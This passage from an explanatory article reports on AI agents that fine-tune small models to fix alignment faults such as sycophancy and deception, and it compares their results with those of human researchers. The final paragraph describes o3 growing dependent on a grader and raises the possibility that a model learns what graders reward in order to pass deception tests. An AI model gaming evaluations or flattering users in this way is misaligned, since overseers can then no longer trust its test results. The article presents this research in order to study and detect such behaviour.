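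The repairs were far from complete. In follow-up experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Still, on the seven faults for which human researchers also proposed ideas, the agents' best method did better than the best human one. The agents had an advantage, though, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

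The rules forbade the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, so about three quarters of the methods used answers that the small models had generated themselves, often as good examples. This fits the idea that training works partly by making existing behaviour more common. The models could already give honest answers some of the time, much as the rhesus monkeys occasionally reconciled before they met the stumptails.

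Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 fine-tuned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The fine-tuned model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour, so its score wasn't due only to the new examples.

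Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because o3's dependence on the grader grew while it was learning to do other things. A model that had only become better at recognising what graders reward could also score well on tests of deception or sycophancy. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help distinguish such a model from one whose honesty doesn't depend on a grader.
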